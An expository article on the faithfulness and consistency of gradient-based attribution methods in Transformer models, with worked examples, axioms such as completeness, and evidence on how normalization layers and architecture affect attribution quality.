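# Faithfulness and consistency of gradient-based attribution in Transformer models

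## How gradient attribution works and what is asked of it

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. They compute the scores from derivatives, which measure how fast the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. Engineers use the scores to find out why a model made a mistake or reached a right answer for a bad reason. Using such scores, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) found in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The methods matured on convolutional image classifiers. In Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many vision models, the scores often fail to match what the output depends on. They also vary with the method and with the reference input that some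 methods need, and how faithful they appear depends on the test used to evaluate them.

Suppose a model gives the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a high sentiment score f(x), where high means praise and low means complaint. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Most readers would expect a large positive number on "superb" and a negative one on "thin". But the model's output may not depend on those words, and nearly all the difficulty is in determining whether it does.

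### Inside a Transformer

Words can't vary continuously, so gradient attribution takes derivatives with respect to their embeddings. An embedding is a vector of d numbers, which the model looks up for each token in a learned table as its first step. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, set d to 512 and added a second vector to encode the token's position. After this step, each token has a running vector, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back, once with attention and once with a feed-forward network.

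Attention moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. For tokens i and j, the attention score is the scaled dot product of i's query with j's key, and the softmax function converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

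The term dₖ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, so the vector for "superb" can include information from "acting". Several of these heads run in parallel (eight in the original model), each with its own matrices. In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, max(0, z). Many newer models use smoother functions, or a gated design that processes the same vector in two branches and multiplies the results.

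Normalization keeps the vectors in a steady range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

LayerNorm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / σ + β

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The original Transformer normalized after each block, and modern ones normalize before it. Llama 2 and similar models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. At the very end a last matrix turns the final vector into raw output scores, called logits, one for each word the model might produce next or, in a classifier, one for each class.

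Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace the problems with gradient attribution in Transformers to attention, gating, normalization and the smoother activation functions. The first three all multiply or divide one function of the input by another, and the activation functions do the same on a smaller scale. A classical convolutional network, by contrast, is a linear function plus a constant close to any given input.

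### From a derivative to a token's score

The oldest gradient attribution is saliency, the bare gradient, usually without its sign:

saliencyᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is a single input number. Each token is represented by d such numbers, so its gradient is a vector. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the usual way to reduce this vector to one score is to take its norm (its length).

Saliency measures how sensitive the output is, which differs from how much an input contributed. A linear model shows the gap. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) whatever the input, while the amount that the first feature adds to this particular output is w₁x₁. Gradient × input carries that product over to networks:

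(gradient × input)ᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For token t, the score is the sum of these products over all the dimensions of its embedding, Σₖ xₜₖ · ∂f/∂xₜₖ, which is the dot product of embedding and gradient. A token's score can therefore be near zero either because nothing in the token affects the output or because large effects cancel. For example, an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.5) give products of 0.6 and −0.5, so the score is 0.1. The norm of the same gradient is about 0.58, but it does not indicate direction.

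Both scores depend on the slope at one point, and the slope there can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 0.5 the slope is 1, and gradient × input returns 0.5, which equals the output. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the slope is 0, so saliency and gradient × input both assign zero to the function's only input. This is called saturation. A sentiment model could also saturate on a glowing review. Once several words have raised the score to its maximum, a small change to any one of them does not change the score.

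Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues built to deal with this, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "no information", and it follows the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

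Nobody solves the integral exactly for a real network. In practice a Riemann sum stands in for it, the average of the gradients at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Mehri and colleagues use 50 steps, a common order of magnitude. In the example, 24 of the 50 points fall on the slope, and the sum is 2 × 24/50 = 0.96 (with the slope at the corner set to zero, as software usually does). Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5 percent, though a strongly nonlinear translation model took 100 to 1,000. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that with a single step and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient × input. Avoiding saturation therefore takes about 50 gradient computations instead of one, and somebody has to choose a baseline. For text, Sundararajan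 and colleagues chose the all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no word.

### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

To justify IG, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote down properties that any attribution should have and looked for a method that has them. They did not rely on test scores because, when a score looked wrong, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural inputs that the test had created.

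*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x. The derivative of g is Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′). This also provides a check on the numerical integration, since if the computed attributions don't sum to f(x) − f(x′), too few steps were used.

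*Sensitivity* has two parts. First, if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The saturated example shows that plain gradients violate this requirement. Any complete method satisfies it, because the one differing feature must account for the entire difference in output. Second, a feature that the function does not depend on must get a score of zero.

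*Implementation invariance* requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attribution, however their insides differ. Gradients pass automatically, since a derivative depends on the function alone. The requirement does exclude some well-known methods. DeepLIFT, for instance, works backward through the layers with ratios of changes (how much a unit's output differs from its value at the baseline, over how much its input does) in place of derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two small networks:

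f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both output 1, and IG returns (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output score backward using a chosen rule for each layer, also gives different attributions for the two networks.

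These axioms do not determine a unique attribution. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), again with a zero baseline. IG gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller number, which determines the output. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over the orders in which features could switch from baseline to input, gives ½ to each. Both splits satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". Adding linearity (the attribution of a weighted sum of networks is the weighted sum of their attributions) and equal treatment of interchangeable features makes IG the only option, but only among methods that integrate gradients along one path.

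Some researchers doubt that completeness is worth having. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending the use of IG to relate features inside a network, drew a reply from a commenter who saw no need for the property and thought no sensible method could provide it. The defense was that scores with no fixed total are hardly attributions. That is a fair point about what the scores should add up to, but it does not show that scores with the right total describe the model.

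### Faithful to the model, or convincing to people

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. In the film review, a heat map that highlights "superb" is plausible. But if the model responds to the word "but", because reviews in its training data that turned on a "but" tended to end positively, the heat map is unfaithful, and its plausibility makes it more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.

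They therefore argue that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations. Anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation this way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations improve people's decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the more sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached that answer.

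They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Every explanation simplifies and so fails on some input, which makes it more useful to know how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats faithfulness and plausibility as separate qualities, and adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

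### Removing words and watching the output

Nearly all the proxies delete something. The simplest is leave-one-out (LOO), the change in the output when a single token disappears:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Leave-one-out (LOO) ablation removes one token at a time, so a sentence of n tokens takes n extra runs of the model. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, labels this kind of ablation "ground truth" but warns that it produces unnatural inputs. LOO can also miss the importance of redundant tokens. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either would be enough for a high score, removing one at a time changes the score little, so LOO rates both as unimportant. Gradient × input estimates a similar quantity, which is how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant.

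Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a group of tokens together. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, define them for the tokens r that an attribution ranks highest, where m(x) is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

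Removing the tokens that matter should lower the probability of the model's prediction, so high comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is also good, because those tokens alone should nearly preserve the prediction. If the model gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, 0.40 with "superb" deleted, and 0.95 for "superb" on its own, then the comprehensiveness of "superb" is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, which is negative because the model is more confident without the rest of the sentence.

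Both numbers depend on how many tokens r contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and average the results:

AOPC = (1 / (|B| + 1)) Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)], for k = 0, …, |B|

where |B| is the number of cut-offs and rₖ the tokens removed at cut-off k. The letters stand for "area over the perturbation curve", and the version for sufficiency keeps the tokens where this one deletes them.

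DeYoung and colleagues' results on movie reviews show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely. For a single classifier, they scored the words using attention weights, simple gradients, LIME (which fits a small linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the text) and random values.

| Word scores | Agreement with human-marked evidence | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
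|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agrees with the annotators barely more than chance does, but it scores best on both deletion measures. These measures may favor LIME because both they and LIME rely on altered texts. More generally, Sun notes that deletion can make the input unlike anything the model was trained on, or remove useful context. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still the usual tests for highlighted words.

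### Four kinds of consistency

Consistency is the degree to which attributions agree with one another. Researchers use the word for at least four comparisons, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Consistency between methods concerns whether two methods agree when they explain the same output of the same model. They disagree on the saturated function, where gradient × input returns 0 and IG returns 1. The two formulas define different quantities, so a mismatch alone does not show that either contains an error. But a user who runs only one of them learns less than the heat map appears to show.

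Consistency can be tested between settings of one method by changing the baseline, the number of steps, or the way a token's dimensions are reduced to one score. Sarpong and Commey use the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). IG gives each feature ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives everything to x₂ when it is (1, 0). Deletion methods have the same problem. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that replacing a feature with zero, its mean or a random value should in theory lead to similar results but often does not.

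If two inputs are nearly the same and the model treats them alike, their attributions should also be similar. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the underlying assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Testing whether attributions stay similar is easy for images, since one can add a little noise. It is harder for text, because even swapping "superb" for "excellent" changes a whole token, and someone has to judge whether the meaning is the same.

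For two networks that compute the same function, consistency means implementation invariance, which gradient methods satisfy by construction. Comparisons between retrained models are looser. In a typical set-up, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model with identical settings but different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data, the units dropped out during training, and the starting values of the final classifier. It kept the copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly, picked texts that all of them labeled the same way, and compared their LRP explanations for those texts.

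When such copies produce different attributions, the method may be unstable, or the copies may have learned to rely on different words. Jacovi and Goldberg report that much of the field assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, differing attributions would mean the method is at fault. But the assumption is doubtful for models that agree only on the texts that were checked. Matching attributions are weak evidence of faithfulness too, because a method that always gave all the credit to the first word of a sentence would pass every one of these comparisons except the one with other methods.

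## Why gradients account for the output of a ReLU network

In the ReLU networks on which gradient attribution matured, the derivatives at a single input are enough to reconstruct the output exactly, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. The proof starts with a network that has no biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights. Doubling the input of this network doubles the output, and in general f(kx) = k · f(x) for every positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k, at k = 1, gives

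f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is the sum of the gradient × input scores, so in a bias-free ReLU network these scores add up to the output without averaging gradients along a path. They also equal IG from a zero baseline, according to *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), because the gradient is constant from zero to x. One gradient computation therefore gives the same result as 50 along the path. Sarpong and Commey note that a basic form of LRP also reduces to gradient × input on these networks, so all three methods must give the same scores here, although they often disagree on other networks.

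### Adding the biases

Most networks do have biases. To include them, Mehri and colleagues start from functions that are *locally affine*. A function is locally affine at x if, for every z close enough to x,

f(z) = Wz + u

where the matrix W and the vector u stay fixed within that neighborhood but can differ in another. ReLU is locally affine everywhere except at zero: its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below.

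They then call a function *FullGrad-complete* if the input terms and the bias terms together add up to the output:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼ · ∂f/∂cⱼ

where the cⱼ are all the biases in the network. The name comes from FullGrad, the method in which Srinivas and Fleuret score biases as well as inputs.

A unit that computes ReLU(2a − b + 1) outputs 6 at a = 3 and b = 1, because the sum inside is positive and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The derivatives of the output are 2 for a, −1 for b and 1 for the bias. Multiplying each derivative by the corresponding value gives 6, −1 and 1, which add up to the output of 6. Gradient × input leaves out the bias term, so its total is 5.

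If the bias in the example is −1 instead of 1, IG spreads its effect over the two inputs, whereas FullGrad lists it separately. The output is then 4, but gradient × input still gives 6 and −1, which add up to 5. IG from a zero baseline gives 4.8 and −0.8, which add up to 4, because the unit is off for the first fifth of the path and this brings both average slopes closer to zero.

Gradient × input leaves out the biases, and how much it misses as a result depends on the network. Srinivas and Fleuret counted the running averages stored in batch normalization layers as implicit biases, and observed that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. But when Mehri and colleagues dropped the bias terms from their corrected attributions for one Transformer, a deletion score fell only from 71.7 to 71.5. Biases may matter more for the total than for the ranking of the features.

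### From single layers to a whole network

Mehri and colleagues extend the property from layers to networks in three steps.

For an affine layer Wx + c, multiplying the input and the bias by their respective gradients and adding the results gives the output. The derivative with respect to x is W and the derivative with respect to c is 1, so the two terms are Wx and c. This covers linear layers, convolutions and average pooling. It also covers batch normalization after training, because the layer then uses a stored mean and standard deviation and only rescales and shifts its input. The same property holds for ReLU except at zero, because ReLU is affine near every other input.

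The shares still sum to the output when layers are stacked. Suppose a second layer multiplies the 6 from the example by 3 and adds a bias of −4, for an output of 14. The chain rule multiplies every earlier derivative by 3, so the shares become 18 for a, −3 for b and 3 for the first bias. The new bias contributes −4, which brings the total to 14. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of layers.

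Addition also preserves this property, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so it preserves the property too. Both deep convolutional networks and Transformers depend on residual connections.

Mehri and colleagues prove that classical convolutional networks are FullGrad-complete almost everywhere, and they take this to explain why gradient attribution succeeded on them. That explanation is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed.

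### The layers that break it

The Transformer layers that are not locally affine are softmax attention, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, and gated feed-forward layers such as SwiGLU. Each multiplies or divides one input-dependent quantity by another. Batch normalization is affine at inference because it divides by a stored constant. For example, SiLU outputs 0.731 at an input of 1, but gradient × input gives 0.928.

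With these layers in the network, the sum of the input and bias terms no longer has to match the output. Mehri and colleagues found that the sum differed from the output by 11.0 on average across seven Transformer image classifiers.

None of this is specific to Transformers. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, uses LayerNorm and GELU, and MambaOut, a vision model without attention, multiplies two branches. LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language processing before Transformers, contain many gates. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) breaks their computation into linear maps, running sums, and products of the form tanh(signal) × sigmoid(gate). *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) points out that these products make LRP differ from gradient × input, since the two are equal only when ReLU and max pooling are the sole nonlinearities. MLP-Mixer,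 an image model that mixes patches with feed-forward layers instead of attention, also benefits from the correction that Mehri and colleagues propose. Whether a network is FullGrad-complete therefore depends on its layers, which its architecture family only roughly indicates.

### Are attributions worse on Transformers?

The most direct evidence that they are comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. Their test checks only the sign of the top score. It takes the feature x* with the largest score in absolute value, w*, removes it, and counts a violation if

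w* · [m(x) − m(x without x*)] < 0

where m is the same probability as in comprehensiveness. If "superb" gets the largest score in a film review, that score is positive, and deleting the word makes the model more confident in its verdict, the attribution has the direction wrong. Liu and colleagues removed features in three ways (deleting them, blocking attention to them, and substituting a mask token) and averaged the results.

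| Scores | Violations, other attention models | Violations, Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Gradient × input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

The other models are mostly convolutional networks and LSTMs with one attention layer on top. On the Transformers, the sign of the top gradient × input score was no better than chance. Liu and colleagues report the increase for attention × gradient as 14% in their text, but it is about 22 percentage points according to their averages. The 14% figure matches the gap to GenAtt, a variant that combines attention and gradients across all layers and had a 21.2% violation rate on Transformers.

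They suspected that depth contributed to the violations. When they added more nonlinear layers to the convolutional and LSTM models, violations rose for almost every method on two datasets of reviews. This supports their suspicion, but they did not vary the depth of a Transformer.

The comparison is also confounded by task, because both Transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about images, while most of the other models classified text. BUTD, an attention model that is not a Transformer, answers the same kind of question from the same kind of image features. It is only a partial control, since it differs from the Transformers in much more than its layer types. But IG had only 4% violations on BUTD, so the task alone probably doesn't account for the gap.

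Other studies hold the task fixed and mostly agree. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a Transformer on the same three text datasets. On two of them, attributions scored highest overall for the convolutional network, then the LSTM, then the Transformer. Even so, gradient methods ranked first or second for all three architectures, so a Transformer user gains little by switching to another type of method.

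For images, *XAI-Units* (2025) trained a small convolutional network and a small vision Transformer to classify shapes on uninformative backgrounds. More than 90% of the attribution fell inside the shape for the convolutional network, compared with about 70% for the Transformer. The paper suggests that this is because a Transformer can attend to any patch from the start, while a convolutional network combines neighboring pixels first. This explanation is unrelated to completeness.

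Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth ran the most careful of these comparisons in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They cut each image into 16 patches, deleted one patch at a time, and correlated the drop in the class score with that patch's attribution. They first fine-tuned every model on images with missing patches so that such images would not be unfamiliar. Most attribution methods did best on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, worse on the deeper ResNet-50, and worst on the vision Transformer ViT-B/16.

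Their other results make it hard to attribute this whole decline to the Transformer's layers. Scores fell steadily from an 18-layer ResNet to a 152-layer one, although every ResNet in that series is FullGrad-complete. They fell again when the network became wider. Removing batch normalization raised them, although batch normalization doesn't break completeness either. Accuracy rose as scores fell, from 72.1% for VGG-16 to 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 82.7% for ViT-B/16. Perhaps more capable models are harder to summarize with one number per patch.

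*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models and found large differences even among the Transformers. It measured how much of each attribution fell on the object, which would be 18% for a random map. For gradient × input, the share was 44% on ResNet-50 and 31% on ViT-B/16, but 46% on MobileViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention. Small changes to the image also altered gradient × input scores more than three times as much on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. Neither measure is a test of faithfulness, since a model may really use the background. The paper's standard faithfulness test gave values near zero for every method on every model, so it could not be used to rank them. The models also ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size could explain part of the difference.

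Together, the studies make it likely that gradient attributions are less faithful on typical Transformers than on typical convolutional networks. They do not show how much of the gap comes from losing FullGrad-completeness and how much from depth, size or the way Transformers combine distant parts of an input.

### What completeness does not buy

Attributions can sum to the output and still be divided badly. In the saturated function from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, FullGrad assigns the entire output to a bias and nothing to x, even though lowering x to zero would reduce the output to zero.

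Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no saliency map with one score per input can, in general, both determine the output and depend only on the linear function that applies around the input. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, which is one more number than D scores can hold. IG has only the first property. In their example, the function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, IG returns (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). It scores x₁ higher at the first point and x₂ higher at the second, even though 3x₁ + x₂ applies at both, because most of the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where the function is x₁ + 3x₂.

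Real ReLU networks have very many of these regions, and the slope can jump at every border, so their gradients are noisy. On ResNet-50, gradient × input reached a correlation of only 0.07 in the patch-deletion test of Hesse and colleagues, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, and IG reached 0.196. More sophisticated formulas may not avoid this problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods satisfying completeness, sensitivity and linearity stay close to gradient × input on smooth enough models, and so may inherit its tendency to act like an edge detector.

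SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which makes the maps more stable but not more accurate. Nishankar and colleagues found it about three times as stable as the plain gradient on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues found that adding it to gradient × input lowered the correlation from 0.07 to about zero.

On text, a method that does not satisfy completeness can outperform methods that do. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted tokens that determined the label in the training data of LSTM and BERT classifiers (BERT is a Transformer), then tested whether attribution methods identified them. Methods that performed well on one model often did not perform well on the other, and IG sometimes performed very poorly. For finding simple token combinations in BERT, the paper recommended the length of the gradient vector, an unsigned score whose sum over tokens has no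 particular meaning.

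## Normalization layers cancel the signal

LayerNorm and RMSNorm break completeness. Almost none of the total gradient × input score at the output of such a layer reaches its input, however large that total is. This happens because the layer's output does not depend on the overall size of its input, which is also the property that makes normalization useful in training.

### Why the scores add up to zero

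Written with the variance Var of the entries of x, the core of LayerNorm is

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(Var + ε)

Here ε is a small constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. The learned scale and shift that follow are affine, so they do not break completeness.

Suppose first that ε is zero. Multiplying x by a positive number k multiplies the mean, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by k as well. The k in the numerator cancels the k in the denominator, so y(kx) = y(x). The differentiation that made the scores of a bias-free ReLU network add up to the output now gives

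Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0

for every output yⱼ, because y(x) does not contain k and its derivative with respect to k is zero.

For the input x = (5, 3, 1), the mean is 3, the deviations are 2, 0 and −2, and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the first normalized value is 2/1.63 = 1.22. The table shows two attributions for this value, one computed with ordinary derivatives and one with the denominator frozen, which treats the 1.63 as a constant in the backward pass.

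| Input value | Gradient | Gradient × input | Gradient, denominator frozen | Gradient × input, denominator frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.61 | −0.20 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total | | 0 | | 1.22 |

If the 5 rises slightly, its deviation from the mean grows, but so does the standard deviation in the denominator. The larger denominator cancels three quarters of the increase, so the gradient is 0.10 instead of 0.41. Holding the denominator constant prevents this cancellation, and the scores again add up to the output.

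The scores can have the right total and still be split badly among the entries. Adding 10 to every entry gives (15, 13, 11), which LayerNorm maps to the same output. The frozen scores change to 6.12, −2.65 and −2.25. They still add up to 1.22, but each one depends on an offset that the layer removes.

Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so the slope in that direction is correctly zero. The error comes from reading the products of slopes and inputs as shares of the output.

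In practice ε is positive, so a little of the score survives. To find out how much, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treated the layer as two steps. Subtracting the mean is linear and passes on the whole total. The division then sends score down by two routes. The numerator passes on the full total, and the denominator passes on a negative amount, equal to Var/(ε + Var) of that total. If R stands for the gradient × input score at each point, the result is

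Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

The surviving share is therefore ε/(ε + Var). With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, it is 0.001 percent. Even with a variance as low as 0.0004, it is only 2.4 percent. Mehri and colleagues reached the same factor for each output separately:

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = yⱼ · ε/(Var + ε)

As ε approaches zero, so does the right-hand side.

RMSNorm, the version without the mean, has the same problem:

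yᵢ = xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ²)

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm works well because of its scale invariance and does not need to subtract the mean. The two layers performed about equally well in the paper's translation experiments. RMSNorm divides its input by RMS(x). Since RMS(kx) = k · RMS(x) for k > 0, scaling the input by k leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient × input scores add up to zero, as they do with LayerNorm. With a positive ε under the square root, they instead add up to a fraction ε/(ε + RMS²) of the total at the layer's output.

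For (5, 3, 1), the first RMSNorm output is 1.46 and the attribution scores are 0.42, −0.38 and −0.04. Freezing the denominator changes the scores to 1.46, 0 and 0, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the other two entries affect the first output only through the denominator. RMSNorm is simpler than LayerNorm but has the same attribution problem, because it keeps the denominator that causes it.

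### Why a whole Transformer still has scores

Gradient × input would be useless on Transformers if the model's output depended on the embeddings only through a normalization layer directly above them. The method scores each token by summing over the entries of its embedding, and normalization cancels the signal within each token's vector separately, so every token would score almost exactly zero.

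Residual connections usually prevent this by carrying the vector around the normalization. Suppose a block computes x + LayerNorm(x) for x = (5, 3, 1). Its first output is 5 + 1.22 = 6.22. The gradient × input scores for that output are 5.51, −0.61 and 0.10. They add up to 5, which includes the residual connection's full contribution but omits the 1.22 from the normalized branch.

How much goes missing in a real model depends on where the normalization sits. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compare three placements, in which Module stands for an attention or feed-forward block:

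Post-LN: y = Norm(x + Module(x))

Pre-LN: y = x + Module(Norm(x))

Peri-LN: y = x + Norm(Module(Norm(x)))

The original Transformer used Post-LN, which normalizes the main path. Every route from the embeddings to the output therefore passes through the first normalization, where the total attribution from later layers cancels. Individual embeddings can still get positive or negative scores because the attention block before that normalization mixes the tokens. These scores have a nonzero total only to the extent that the first block's output does not grow in proportion to its input, for example because of biases or because the attention weights change with the input.

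In Pre-LN, the main path is free of normalization until the end. Llama 3 uses this design and adds one final normalization before the output. That last layer has an odd consequence, which is easiest to see in a model with a single block. Let m be what the block adds to x, and let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the sum x + m. Because the final normalization removes the effect of scale,

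g · (x + m) = 0, and therefore g · x = −g · m

The block normalizes its own input, so m does not change when x is scaled, and the gradient × input scores of the embeddings add up to g · x. This sum is therefore the negative of the block's own score. If the block raises the output, the embedding scores have a negative sum. The relation is more complicated with more blocks, because later blocks receive a mixture of x and earlier updates, and scaling x changes that mixture.

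Peri-LN normalizes both the input and the output of each block. Kim and colleagues count Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 among the models that do this. The residual connection still gives the gradient a direct path here. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) writes the derivative of a Peri-LN attention block as the identity matrix, which comes from the residual connection, plus a term that contains the derivative of the normalization. However, the full version that Kim and colleagues define also normalizes the embeddings before the first block, and no residual connection bypasses that step. Gradient × input on the raw embeddings would then be nearly zero for every token, whatever the rest of the network computes, so the scores would have to be computed on the normalized embeddings instead.

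The gradient at a normalization layer can be large and still produce a total attribution of zero, because it is perpendicular to the input. This cancellation is different from the vanishing gradients that Post-LN is known for, which are small in every direction and slow training.

### The totals in trained models

Ali and colleagues plotted each example's output score against the sum of its attributions for two small trained models. If an attribution method conserves the total, every point lies on the diagonal. One model classified sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative. The other, a two-layer Graphormer (a Transformer for graphs), recognized handwritten digits from MNIST images that had been converted into graphs of small patches.

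Gradient × input strayed far from the diagonal on both. On MNIST, Ali and colleagues describe its totals as "almost anticorrelated" with the output, so a higher digit score tended to come with a lower sum of attributions. They call this surprising and do not trace the cause. The sign reversal in a single-block model with a final normalization shows one way it could happen. When Ali and colleagues froze both the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator, the points moved close to the diagonal. They attribute the small remaining errors to biases. Because they froze both in this test, the plots do not show how much of the error came from normalization alone.

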